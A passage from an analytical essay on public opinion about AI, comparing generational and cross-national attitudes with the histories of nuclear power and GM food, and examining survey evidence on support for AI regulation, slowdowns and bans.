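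That will change as they age. By the end of 2034 they will be 30 to 37. If they have formed a lasting view, they should still be worried after leaving the 18–29 group, and more worried than the people just older than them. If their worry comes from being young, they will have calmed down and a new set of people in their twenties will be worried instead. If something that happened between 2024 and 2026 caused the worry, it should fade in both groups or spread to the rest of the public.

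Interviewing the same people repeatedly would give an earlier hint by showing whether people turning 30 keep their views. Another round of Pew's 37-country survey, whose 2026 results Lippert reports with a chapter on young people, would also help by showing whether the young are turning against AI in places where it has had less effect on office work. The fifth prediction was that the gap between young and old would differ between countries, and it does, from 41 points in Greece in 2025 to very little in the United States. This is weak support for the theory, because almost any other theory would allow for it too.

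### How slowly generations change a public

Even a real and permanent generation gap takes a long time to change what a country thinks. The yearly change is:

change in the average = share of adults replaced each year × gap between those arriving and those leaving

If 2% of adults are replaced each year by people whose support for something differs by 10 points, the average moves by 0.2 points a year, or 1 point after five years and 5 points after 25. It would take about nine years for the change to reach 1.8 points, the margin of error in Pew's 2026 survey. This shift is small enough to ignore when planning for the next election, but probably not when designing an agency meant to last fifty years.

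In *Are Robots Becoming Unpopular?*, Gnambs and Appel (2019) used Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, to compare attitudes to robots in 27 countries in 2012, 2014 and 2017. Europeans became more negative, especially about robots in the workplace. By the same arithmetic, only about a tenth of adults were replaced in those five years, so most of the decline came from people changing their minds, unless the new adults were vastly more hostile to robots than the people who had died. The decline also happened years before ChatGPT, so the souring of opinion since 2022 may not be entirely new.

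For AI, generational replacement is also a poor guide to the direction of change. In 2023, concern was 42% in Pew's youngest group and 61% in its oldest. A forecaster who assumed that both groups would keep their views would have predicted that American concern would fall by almost 0.4 points a year, or about one point by 2026. But the national figure was the same in 2026, and young people had become more worried than people aged 50 to 64.

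## What nuclear power and genetically modified food show about lasting differences

AI polling covers too few years to show whether a gap between countries will last. Polling on nuclear power goes back to the 1970s, and polling on genetically modified (GM) food, which comes from plants or animals whose genes scientists have altered directly, goes back to the early 1990s. Public opinion on both technologies diverged between countries, and some of the decisions governments made at the height of each controversy stayed in place after much of the alarm behind them had faded.

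### Three nuclear accidents

Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues (2018), in *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe*, used polls taken in 60 countries between 1977 and 2016. They measured acceptance in each country and year as the share of supporters among people who either favoured or opposed nuclear power. When they had several polls for one year, they kept the most favourable, so their figures probably overstate support, though this should affect changes over time less than levels.

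Acceptance of nuclear power fell after each of three accidents. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, the median fall across 11 countries was 0.11. After a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded in April 1986 and spread fallout over much of the Northern Hemisphere, the median fall was 0.33 across 17 countries. After a tsunami knocked out the backup power at the Fukushima plant in Japan in March 2011, it was 0.17 across 32 countries. Bauer and colleagues appear to have measured acceptance as supporters minus opponents, in which case a fall of 0.33 means that, on balance, about one in six people with an opinion changed sides.

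In the United States, much of the decline in support for nuclear power was unrelated to accidents. Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reports that supporters had outnumbered opponents by three to one in a Harris poll in the 1970s, but by only two to one in October 1978, five months before the accident. After the accident, 42% of Americans said it had made them less inclined to support nuclear power and another 42% said it had not affected their opinion, according to HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*. Support then fell from 55% in 1989 to 45% in 1999, a decade with no accident of that size (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says*, 1999). In France and Sweden, opinion became more favourable after Three Mile Island.

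The reaction to Chernobyl varied even more. *Shifting Public Perceptions of Nuclear Risk* (Hohenemser and Renn, 1988) compared each country's rise in opposition with the radiation dose its average resident would receive over 50 years.

| Country | Rise in opposition soon after Chernobyl (points) | Average 50-year dose (millisieverts) |
|---|---|---|
| Yugoslavia | 36 | 3.5 |
| Finland | about 30 | 0.83 |
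| Greece | about 30 | 0.48 |
| France | 12 | 0.22 |
| United States | 6 | 0.004 |

Opposition to nuclear power was slow to subside after Chernobyl. A year after the accident, it was still 24 points above its earlier level in Yugoslavia, and by early 1988 it had not returned to its earlier level in any Western country with polls. Worldwide, acceptance recovered gradually from the late 1980s until Fukushima, then fell again.

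### Why the same accident moved some publics more

Hohenemser and Renn concluded that the public response was surprisingly rational because it was roughly proportional to exposure. The personal danger was small everywhere outside the Soviet Union. Even in Poland, where the average dose was among the highest, they estimated the extra risk of dying from cancer at 4 to 8 in 100,000. But people in heavily exposed countries also heard more warnings about milk and vegetables, and those warnings could have produced the same pattern as fear of the dose.

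Comparing areas within one country gives better evidence, because everyone has the same government and national press. *The electoral consequences of environmental accidents* (Mehic, 2023) matched answers to a yearly Swedish survey with the Chernobyl fallout in each person's home municipality. Support for nuclear power fell further where more fallout landed. This difference began to shrink in the late 1980s, within a few years of the accident, but areas with more fallout still gave the Green Party extra votes in most later elections.

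Fallout cannot explain Europe's reactions to Fukushima, which sent almost no radiation there. Support for nuclear power minus opposition fell by about 51 points in Italy but only 7 in Finland. Bauer and colleagues think that each country interpreted Fukushima through its memory of Chernobyl. Across 11 countries, the size of the reaction to Chernobyl correlated at 0.84 with the size of the reaction to Fukushima 25 years later. With so few countries, the true correlation could be between about 0.5 and 0.95, and Italy, which reacted most strongly both times, has a large effect on the estimate. A lasting anti-nuclear movement could also produce the correlation, even if people remembered little about Chernobyl.

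The other proposed cause, a rise in support before 2011, is less convincing. It was associated with a weaker reaction to Fukushima in one set of countries and a stronger one in another. Among 23 countries, support fell most in Bulgaria, Hungary, Lithuania and Romania, where nuclear power had been most popular and so had more support to lose.

Public opinion may be less prone to sudden swings where people have already debated a technology. When Ipsos polled 24 countries two months after Fukushima, 66% of South Korean opponents of nuclear power said the accident had made them oppose it, compared with 10% of Swedish opponents (Dalton, 2011, *Public Opinion Influenced by Fukushima-Daiichi, Says Global Survey*). Sweden had held a referendum on nuclear power in 1980, so most Swedish opponents already had reasons to oppose it. But South Korea is also much closer to Japan, and Bauer and colleagues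 found that people exaggerate how much they have changed their minds when pollsters ask them afterwards.

Hohenemser and Renn report that opposition to nuclear power rose far less in France after Chernobyl than in Finland or Greece, even though 63% of French people thought their government was not telling the truth about the accident. Prediction 3, that trust in those in charge reduces perceived risk, does not explain this case well.

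### People who were young at the time

Denmark offers the clearest evidence of a generation keeping its view. Danish politicians argued about nuclear power in the 1970s and early 1980s, dropped the subject in 1985 and did not return to it until 2022. Hedegaard and Kongshøj's *Atomkraft, ja tak* compares a 2022 survey with Danish election studies from 1979 and 1981. Danes who were in their formative years during the first debate were still especially critical in 2022, particularly if they were left-wing or worried about the climate. Younger Danes with the same politics were much less opposed, having grown up hearing nuclear power discussed as a possible answer to climate change.

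The Danish pattern fits Prediction 5, that people keep the view they form in their late teens and early twenties. Americans show something similar. AGCI's *August 2024 Research Review* (2024) describes research in which people born in the 1990s or later were less likely to oppose nuclear energy or feel negatively about it.

Russians' expectations of another Chernobyl have fallen too much for generational replacement to be the main cause. In 2000, 69% thought that a second Chernobyl could happen in the coming years, and by 2019 30% did. A sociologist at the polling organisation told reporters that "the generation that remembers the accident is disappearing" (The Moscow Times, 2019). But if about 2% of adults are replaced each year, only about a third were replaced in those 19 years. Even if everyone who died had expected another disaster and no new adult did, the share would have fallen by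 about 32 points, not 39. Many Russians who remembered the accident must have stopped expecting another one.

Support for nuclear power in Russia rose even more, from 14% in 1990 to 78% in 2026, according to Goble's *On 40th Anniversary of Chernobyl Disaster, Nearly 80 Percent of Russians Prepared* (2026). The 2026 figure comes from a state-owned pollster in a country that exports reactors, so respondents' caution may have inflated it, as in China, but probably doesn't explain the whole 64-point rise.

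### The return of support

Support has also grown in democracies. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Energy and Public Opinion* finds a rise over the past decade in most regular national surveys. The association represents the industry, but the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the German Greens, describes the same change. It reports that Poland, which abandoned a half-built plant because of Chernobyl, plans to build reactors again forty years after the accident, and that memories of it are fading (Heinrich Böll Foundation, *Polish Anti-Nuclear Movement*, 2026).

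American polls show rising support for nuclear power but differ on its level. In a survey by Stanford University and the research institute Resources for the Future, support rose from 33% in 2013 to 44% in 2024 (American Nuclear Society, *America's voting public shows inertia on climate change*). ecoAmerica's *Momentum Builds for Nuclear as Americans Push for Clean Energy Solutions* reports a rise from 49% in 2018 to 58% in 2025. *Public Opinion 2026* (2026), by Bisconti Research, a pollster that works for the nuclear industry, reports 77% in favour and everyone else opposed. In that poll 30% were strongly in favour and 5% strongly against, so about two thirds had no strong view.

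These weak opinions could change again. The Breakthrough Institute, which favours nuclear power, reviewed fifty years of research in *Nuclear Cognition* (2022). The review concludes that most Americans think about nuclear power only when a pollster raises it. It also finds that the benefits people see in nuclear power predict their support better than the risks they see.

### How Europe and the United States parted over GM food

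GM crops spread through American farming in the late 1990s with little public argument. By about 2001 they made up more than half of the soybeans and over 70% of the cotton grown in the United States, according to *More than a Food Fight* in Issues in Science and Technology. *Worlds apart* (Gaskell, Bauer and colleagues, 1999) examines why Americans seemed untroubled by a technology that caused Europeans so many difficulties.

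Europeans had not always objected to genetic modification. In 1991, 74% of people in the EU thought genetic engineering research on plants was worthwhile and should be encouraged, but in 2005 only 27% supported GM food (*Revisiting GMOs*). Comparing these figures exaggerates the change, since a person can approve of research on plants without wanting to eat the result. *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union* (Gaskell 2000) measures the change better by comparing answers to the same Eurobarometer questions in 1996 and 1999.

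Gaskell counted people as opponents of an application if they thought it useless, risky and morally unacceptable and did not want to encourage it. Supporters thought it useful and acceptable, whether or not they also saw risks. The first two columns of figures give opponents as a share of supporters and opponents combined, and the last two as a share of everyone.

| Application | Opponents among the decided, 1996 | 1999 | Opponents among everyone, 1996 | 1999 |
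|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM food | 39% | 53% | 20% | 24% |
| GM crops | 21% | 34% | 12% | 15% |
| Medicines from GM bacteria | 9% | 13% | 6% | 6% |

Among all Europeans, support for GM food fell from 32% to 21%, while opposition grew by only four points. Opponents became a majority of those with a decided view, but many Europeans gave mixed answers or none.

When GM food reached European shops, Britain had just been through the crisis over BSE, or mad cow disease, in which people learned that officials had been wrong about the safety of beef. Gaskell suggests that this and other food scares made Europeans sensitive about what they ate. The Wilson Quarterly's *Regulating 'Frankenfoods'* describes a similar argument, that European resistance came largely from a loss of confidence in science after events unrelated to genetic engineering. The first GM products were also unlabelled, so people who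 wanted to avoid them could not.

Europeans' trust in regulators fell because many of their governments promoted biotechnology as an industry while also judging its safety. After a long debate, US regulators had settled their rules before genetically modified crops arrived. In Europe, national and EU rules were still in dispute when the first imports arrived, and most people had barely heard of the technology.

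Public unease then changed what shops sold. During ten days in February 1999, alarming headlines in the British press peaked and major retailers refused to stock GM products, according to *GM Foods* (Birks, 2000). Gaskell traces the British withdrawal to a small supermarket chain whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace. Larger chains followed, more to avoid losing customers than because they doubted the products' safety. Shoppers in Gaskell's focus groups took the withdrawal as proof that they had been eating something unsafe for years. In Greece, an intensive campaign against biotechnology led to supermarket boycotts, and by 1999 opponents made up 81% of the decided public, compared with 25% in the Netherlands.

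Gaskell thought prosperity might explain part of the differences within Europe, in line with Prediction 4. Spain, Portugal and Finland, which were modernising quickly, were the most favourable to biotechnology in general, while rich countries such as Austria and Denmark were among the least favourable. But for GM food alone, the rich Netherlands had the fewest opponents and Greece, one of the poorest members, had the most.

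### European attitudes since 1999

Opposition has softened since then, although no single survey question was asked throughout the period. *Public perception of plant gene technologies worldwide* reports that 86% of Europeans were reluctant about GM food in 1999, 66% in 2010 and 60% in 2019. The 1999 figure is far above Gaskell's 53% for that year, so it must use a looser definition of reluctance.

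The latest Eurobarometer on food, the European Food Safety Authority's (EFSA) *2025 Eurobarometer on Food Safety in the EU*, measures concern instead of support. Interviewers spoke to 26,370 people in spring 2025. Those who had heard of at least one food safety topic chose up to five topics that concerned them most. EFSA's *Food safety* (2025) reports that 25% chose GM ingredients, which ranked ninth out of 15 topics, well behind pesticide residues at 39%. Only 9% chose newer methods such as genome editing. When interviewers asked people to name food worries without a list, 6% mentioned GM organisms or biotechnology.

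Even at the height of the controversy in 1999, GM food ranked ninth among eleven concerns in a survey described in *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs*, though countries disagreed about it more than about any other concern. They still disagreed in 2025, when 43% of respondents in Bulgaria chose GM ingredients as a concern, more than chose any other topic.

The generation that was young in 1999 does not stand out. People who were 18 to 25 that year were about 44 to 51 in 2025, and 27% of those aged 40 to 54 chose GM ingredients, compared with 24% of those under 40 and 25% of those aged 55 and over. If the controversy had lastingly changed young adults' views, as the nuclear debate did in Denmark, the 40 to 54 group should differ more from the others.

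### How early opinion becomes fixed

Europe tightened its policy on GM food when public opinion was most hostile. In 1999 the EU in effect stopped approving new GM products, and five of its 15 members still opposed proposed rules that would have allowed approvals to resume. A halt like this removes the reasons people might have had to change their minds, because farmers don't lobby to keep a crop they have never planted and shoppers don't get used to a product they never see. In the United States the crops were already in the fields, so a ban would have cost thousands of farmers money.

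Nuclear power is similar. Once it had decided against reactors, Denmark had no plant workers or host towns with an interest in reopening the question, and it stayed closed for 37 years. Poland's change of course shows that such decisions can be reversed, but it took decades and new reasons. After Fukushima, Germany and Switzerland chose to phase out nuclear power, while Britain planned a large expansion (The Conversation, *Fukushima's positive legacy*, 2013).

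Political parties can also make a disagreement last, though its size may change. The Swedish Greens kept the votes they gained because of Chernobyl even after local attitudes to nuclear power had converged. Danish opinion on nuclear power divided along party lines in 1979, 1981 and 2022. American Republicans have long favoured it more than Democrats, though Energi Media's *US support for nuclear power soars to highest level in a decade* reports that Democratic support is rising.

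Direct benefit seems to matter most for whether people accept a risk. GM bacteria and GM food involve similar techniques, but in 1999 only 13% of people who had formed an opinion opposed medicines made with the bacteria, and 47% supported them despite thinking them risky. The first GM foods helped farmers and manufacturers but offered shoppers no benefit they could notice, so shoppers had no reason to tolerate even a small risk.

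### How far the comparison with AI holds

Attitudes to nuclear power and GM food are evidence against the idea that some nations are generally more fearful of technology than others. Americans accepted GM food more readily than Europeans but are now more worried about AI. The Chinese public is among the most enthusiastic about AI, yet 47% of Chinese respondents had a negative view of GM organisms in a 2016 survey cited in *The state of the 'GMO' debate*. South Koreans worried little about AI in 2025, but their views of nuclear power were among the most affected by Fukushima. If stable national values determined how publics see technological risk, countries should rank more similarly from one technology to the next.

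Unlike GM food, AI is something people use every day, and they notice what it does for them. The many Indians who are both excited and nervous about AI resemble Europeans who thought GM medicines were risky but wanted them anyway. Businesses are also less likely to end the dispute by dropping the technology. A British supermarket could drop GM ingredients without its customers missing anything, but an employer who gave up AI would lose the time it saves. Benefits do not guarantee that people will view AI favorably, though. Young Americans use chatbots more than older Americans do, and they have become more worried.

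AI also changes too fast for old opinions to fit it. The reactors Danes discussed in 2022 worked on the same principle as those of 1980, so a view formed at 20 still applied at 62. Someone who decided in 2023 that chatbots were harmless may have to reconsider now that some systems work for hours without supervision. Images of machines escaping control could last longer, because they do not depend on what any particular product does.

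American concern about AI rose 14 points around ChatGPT's release and has not faded, even though AI has had no accident comparable to Chernobyl. Chernobyl raised American opposition to nuclear power by only 6 points, but the survey questions differ too much for an exact comparison. Unlike a single accident, AI development keeps giving people new systems to react to.

If a serious AI accident happens, the nuclear record suggests that opinion could change most in countries without an established debate about AI. Distance would protect people there less than it protected Americans from Chernobyl, because people everywhere use the same few AI systems. The reaction might still fade within a few years unless governments acted on it quickly.

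The European halt on GM approvals was easy to impose because few Europeans had anything to lose from it. It is too late for a similar halt on chatbots, which millions of people would miss. Limits on more powerful systems would be easier to impose, because nobody uses those systems yet.

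## What rules publics want and how much they care

Countries differ much less in how many people want rules for AI than in how people feel about it. In the 32 countries of Ipsos's 2026 AI Monitor, the share of people excited about AI products ranged from 26% to 83%, while the share who agreed that products should disclose their use of AI ranged from 68% to 91%. Countries have less room to differ on a question that most people agree with, but comparing odds largely corrects for that. The odds of supporting disclosure were about five times as high in the top country as in the bottom one, compared with about fourteen times for excitement.

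Support for rules is also broad when the question is more general. In their 47-country survey, Gillespie and colleagues found that 70% of people thought AI regulation was necessary, and this was the majority view in almost every country. Only 43% thought their country's existing laws were enough, and 87% wanted laws against false information made with AI.

However, people can tell a pollster that AI needs rules without caring much about the issue, and those who agree may want different rules. One may want to stop dangerous systems from being released, and another may want the government to help domestic companies catch up.

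### Choosing between two proposals

A conjoint experiment is a survey experiment in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random, which shows how much each feature counts. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, describe one they ran in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants made nine choices, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Before each set they read a short text on the benefits and risks of AI in that field. One choice looked like this:

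| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the rules would strengthen | People's safety against AI harms | Technological innovation in AI |
| Who would develop them | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| Where they would apply | Nationally | Internationally |

A single choice cannot show whether someone picked Proposal 1 because they care about safety, prefer government to companies or want national rules. But across all the choices, safety was paired equally often with government and companies, and equally often with national and international rules. So if people chose safety proposals more often than innovation proposals, the aim must explain the difference.

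People chose safety proposals 56% of the time and innovation proposals 44% of the time. This understates the preference for safety, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim, and those pairs always split evenly. When the aims differed, about 61% of people must have chosen safety and about 39% innovation (0.43 × 50 + 0.57 × 61 = 56).

The other two features mattered much less. Participants preferred government to technology firms and international rules to national ones, each by about 3 points. The preference for international rules was strongest for warfare, at 5 points. For the workplace, participants had no clear preference between government and firms.

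The table shows the gaps by country, in percentage points. A negative number means that people preferred the opposite. The first column of figures comes from a separate question that asked how much people agreed that AI requires regulation, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Country | AI requires regulation (1–7) | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
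|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | 1.3 | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| United States | 5.40 | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Germany | 5.30 | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| Brazil | 5.28 | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| South Africa | 5.07 | 14.2 | −3.0 | 7.0 |
| India | 4.77 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 5.4 |

The preferences for safety in China and India are small enough to be due to chance. So are the gaps between government and firms in India and South Africa, and the gap between international and national rules in the United States. Lundgren and Tallberg weighted their samples to match each country's population. In India, this meant counting a few less educated people many times over, which made the estimate imprecise. Without the weights, the preferences for safety in China and India are statistically significant but still small.

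Chinese participants agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation, yet they had the weakest preference for safety. They also had by far the strongest preference for government over firms, and they preferred national rules. They may take "regulation" to mean that the state should direct the industry, whether for safety or for growth. Some may have chosen the government out of caution, though a conjoint experiment somewhat reduces that pressure because nobody can tell which feature decided a choice. Either way, high Chinese support for regulation is weak evidence of support for safety regulation.

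The publics therefore agree that AI needs rules but disagree about what the rules are for. Britons, Germans and Americans put safety well ahead of innovation, while Indians and Chinese people barely favour it. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that economic growth matters more to people in developing countries with a large AI industry.

In the experiment, being listed first raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by almost 12 percentage points, nearly as much as aiming at safety did. This does not bias the results, because each feature appeared equally often in both positions, but it suggests that many participants did not feel strongly. About four in ten participants failed an attention check, and in India 53% did. Random answers shrink every gap, so the Indian preference for safety may be stronger than it looks. But even if everyone who failed the check had chosen at random, the gap among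 the remaining Indian participants would be only about 6 points.

### Who puts safety first

Within countries, people who saw AI more as a risk than an opportunity were more likely to agree that it requires regulation. They scored 0.63 points higher on the seven-point scale than people who saw it more as an opportunity, after adjusting for age, education, income and other traits. They also favored safety over innovation more strongly, as did people who thought AI's consequences were unpredictable or expected it to affect them badly.

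Perceived risk predicts what kind of rules people want better than it predicts whether they want any. Its overall correlation with support for regulation was only 0.11, and people who saw AI as an opportunity supported regulation more than people who saw it as neither a risk nor an opportunity. Many optimists seem to want rules too. If views of risk change, as they did in 2023, general demand for rules may hold steady while the priority people give to safety rises or falls with their fears.

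Political ideology and trust in government did not predict support for regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology with questions about equal incomes, public ownership and whether governments should provide for everyone. These are close to the egalitarian and communitarian values in Prediction 2, so the theory fails, at least in explaining who wants AI regulated. The result also suggests that AI rules need not divide left from right, although a party could still make them a partisan issue.

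Support for regulation was 0.60 points higher among people aged 65 and over than among those under 35, and 0.45 points higher among those aged 50 to 64. Even if the whole gap were a permanent difference between generations rather than an effect of age, generational replacement would lower average support by only about 0.01 points a year, so the distinction hardly matters for the next few decades.

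Participants with more education or income also tended to support regulation more. But among those with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job, the preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker than among participants with none of these, and the preference for government over firms was 8.6 points stronger. People in this group are the most likely to advise ministers or work in a ministry.

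A country's level of concern about AI is a poor guide to its support for safety rules. Germans were much less concerned about AI than Americans or Brazilians in Pew's 2025 survey, yet in a separate survey they preferred safety to innovation by a wider margin than Americans did, and by more than twice the Brazilian margin. Germans may see strict product rules as normal rather than as a response to alarm. The two surveys also recruited people differently, and an online panel may have missed many of the most worried Brazilians.

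### Whom people trust to make the rules

Most people want several kinds of regulation at once. Gillespie and colleagues found clear majorities for international law in all 47 countries they surveyed. People usually preferred national government regulation, or joint regulation by government and industry, to leaving industry to regulate itself or creating an independent AI regulator.

Trust in particular regulators varies far more than support for rules. Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries how much they trusted their own country, the EU, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. The median share with at least some trust was 55% for their own country, 53% for the EU, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. The table shows the percentages for eight of the countries.

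| Country | Own country | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 89 | 44 | 64 | 27 |
| Germany | 70 | 71 | 33 | 23 |
| United Kingdom | 57 | 56 | 37 | 24 |
| South Korea | 55 | 53 | 58 | 21 |
| Nigeria | 46 | 72 | 79 | 79 |
| United States | 44 | 43 | 44 | 13 |
| Japan | 41 | 43 | 41 | 7 |
| Greece | 22 | 38 | 37 | 34 |

Nigerians trusted both the United States and China to regulate AI far more than they trusted their own country, and Greeks trusted all three foreign powers more than their own. South Koreans trusted the United States about as much as their own country. Trust in a foreign regulator partly reflects how people see that power in general. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view.

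The people most worried about AI tend to have the least trust in their governments to regulate it. In Greece, 16% of those mainly concerned about AI trusted their country to regulate it, compared with 51% of those mainly excited. The gap was 26 points in South Korea and 20 in the United Kingdom. Pew's question doesn't show whether distrustful people expect rules that are too weak, too strict or badly enforced. People who expect weak rules may campaign for stronger ones, while those who expect incompetence may see no point in having any.

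Trust in a national regulator can also change with an election. In March 2025, two months after a Republican president took office, 54% of Republicans and Republican leaners trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats and Democratic leaners. In most of the countries surveyed, supporters of the governing party were more likely than other people to trust their country to regulate AI. A new government would probably reverse some of these gaps even if the rules and the technology stayed the same.

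Broad support for international rules may be hardest to act on in the United States and China, where it matters most. In the conjoint experiment, Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, and the Chinese preferred national ones. Only 13% of Americans trusted China to regulate AI, and 76% did not. Joint rules with inspections would not require Americans to rely on Chinese regulators alone, but neither survey covered such an arrangement.

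Researchers disagree about whether trust in government makes people want regulation. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, 2025) found in a 2023 online survey of 1,099 American adults that people who trusted government more were more likely to support slowing AI down. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link in the seven countries they studied.

The conflict is smaller than it looks. In the American data, trust in government had almost no correlation with support for slowing AI (−0.05) until the researchers controlled for trust in AI companies and in AI itself. People who trust the government also tend to trust the companies, and people who trust the companies tend to oppose slowing AI, which offsets the positive link between trust in government and support for a slowdown. A campaign that raised trust in institutions generally might therefore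 do little to increase support for regulation.

### Whether people would support regulating anything

People may endorse regulation of any subject because it sounds responsible, and some evidence fits this. When participants in the conjoint experiment rated each proposal from 1 to 7, even the least popular combination, a national rule developed by technology firms to promote innovation, averaged about 4.5, above the neutral score of 4. The most popular, an international government rule to promote safety, averaged about 4.8. Chinese participants rated every proposal higher than people elsewhere did, which Lundgren and Tallberg attribute to response style. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, most people in almost every country endorsed every form of regulation they were asked about.

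These ratings differ little from one rule to another, but people showed clearer preferences when they had to choose. The most popular combination won about 59% of the time and the least popular about 41%. This suggests that people don't approve of regulation only because it sounds responsible, since that would give them no reason to prefer one kind. But they may also have found the phrase "people's safety" more attractive than "technological innovation".

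Bullock and colleagues' survey directly tests whether people agree with statements out of habit. Participants rated their agreement with "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and with the opposite statement, that they opposed it. If nobody agreed by habit, the two averages on the seven-point scale should add up to 8. They were 4.90 and 3.40, which add up to 8.30, so habit seems to have raised each by about 0.15. Removing this effect lowers average support to 4.75, still well above the midpoint of 4. The correction would probably be larger in countries where agreeing by habit is more common.

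Gillespie and colleagues' results also suggest that people don't support regulation just because they tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. In their survey, 70% thought regulation was needed, but only 43% thought existing laws were enough. People who agreed with everything would have agreed with both.

These findings don't show that people want regulation for AI more than for other things. To test that, a pollster could ask a random half of a sample whether AI requires regulation and the other half whether, say, medicines or social media do. If the answers were the same, the 70% figure would reflect attitudes to regulation in general. General support for regulation would still help a politician proposing an AI law, but it would give little protection against an opponent who pointed out what the law would cost.

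### Slowing or stopping development

In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of American adults said AI was moving too fast, 27% said its pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) reports that almost two thirds of Australians thought AI was moving too fast and 46% thought its risks outweighed its benefits. The organisation has an interest in these results because it campaigns for regulation, but its figure for pace is close to the American one.

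People who think AI is moving too fast don't necessarily want the government to slow it down. Someone may wish their employer would stop introducing new software every month but have no opinion about limits on AI laboratories. The 2023 American survey that Bullock and colleagues analysed gives more direct evidence of which rules people want, because respondents answered questions about particular measures. The averages below are on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

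| Measure | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Government regulation that slows down AI development | 4.90 |
| Public campaigns to slow down AI development | 4.88 |
| A global ban on developing sentience in robots and AI | 4.82 |
| A ban on developing general AI that is smarter than humans | 4.66 |
| A global ban on data centres large enough to train AI smarter than humans | 4.64 |

Bans were only slightly less popular than a slowdown, although they are much more drastic. Most participants had probably not thought about what a global ban on large data centres would involve, such as inspections abroad and less computing power for other uses. Answers to the questions on bans varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 2 points on a seven-point scale, so there were many people on each side even though the average was a little above the midpoint.

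Perceived risk was the strongest predictor of support for both slowing AI and bans. After adjusting for trust, demographic traits and exposure to AI, a person one standard deviation higher in perceived risk was 0.49 standard deviations more supportive of slowing AI and 0.59 more supportive of bans. This link is much stronger than the one between perceived risk and general support for regulation in the seven countries. Part of its strength may be artificial, because the risk and policy questions both asked people to agree or disagree with statements, so people who agree by habit would score high on both. But it makes sense that someone needs to be more afraid to want AI stopped than to want it regulated. The surveys on slowing AI all come from the United States and Australia, two of the most worried publics, so they are a poor guide to what South Koreans or Indians would support.

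### When a rule has a cost

The conjoint experiment made people choose between safety and innovation, but neither option had a price. American polls that ask about priorities have the same limitation. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that most registered voters in one poll put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that eight in ten American adults wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. About half thought promoting innovation was highly important, and slightly fewer thought the same about competing with China.

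People in that poll could rate everything as important. If 80% rated human control highly and 50% rated innovation highly, at least 30% rated both highly. The poll does not show what those people would give up if a safety rule delayed a medical treatment or let a Chinese company take the lead. The concern about China is already part of the American debate, since President Trump has opposed slowing AI, arguing that China would gain an advantage.

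People's stated priorities can change with the trade-off they are asked about. Ipsos (2026) surveyed 21 countries for Google and found that people preferred advancing AI to protecting the industries it affects. Google sells AI, so it had an interest in the answer. The result need not contradict the others, because "protecting industries" sounds like a favour to companies that have fallen behind, while "people's safety" sounds like protection for the person answering. Rules that prevent harm to the public will probably keep more support than rules that shield particular businesses, even if both slow AI by the same amount.

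A conjoint experiment could measure how much people would pay for safety by adding a price to each proposal. Suppose safety still raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12 points, and every extra $10 a month on household bills lowered it by 4. People would, on average, accept paying about $30 a month for a safety rule. If each $10 lowered the chance by 12 points, they would accept only $10, and an industry campaign about higher prices could defeat the rule. A pollster who left out the price would see the same preference for safety in both cases.

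### How much AI matters compared with other issues

Balara reports that 77% of American voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation. But a question about AI alone is a poor measure of how much voters care about it relative to other issues, because they might have rated housing, health care and crime just as urgent.

In Public First's 15-country poll, according to GZERO Media (2026), slightly more than one person in three named the development of AI as one of their main worries for the coming five years. That put AI ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry, although few voters had any opinion about AI five years earlier. The sample included Singapore, Nigeria and Vietnam as well as rich Western countries, so the result does not come only from the publics most worried about AI.

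The question probably overstates AI's weight in politics today. It asked about the next five years, whereas voters often decide based on this year's prices and wages. Pollsters also get higher figures when they name a subject than when they wait for people to raise it. In the 2025 Eurobarometer on food, about four times as many people chose GM ingredients from a list as mentioned them unprompted. If the same holds for AI, the share who would name it unprompted could be far below a third.

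Neither American party has an advantage on AI yet. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, but few thought either party was better at dealing with it. A voter who wants stricter rules has little reason to switch parties if both seem equally unlikely to provide them.

A small minority can outweigh a large majority that cares less about an issue. Suppose 70% of voters want a safety law, but only one in 50 of them would change their vote over it. Another 10% oppose the law, and one in five of them would change their vote. Supporting the law would then gain a politician votes from 1.4% of the electorate and lose votes from 2%. A politician who saw only the 70% would think it was safe to vote for the law, but might reconsider after learning how much each side cared.

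## When public opinion becomes law

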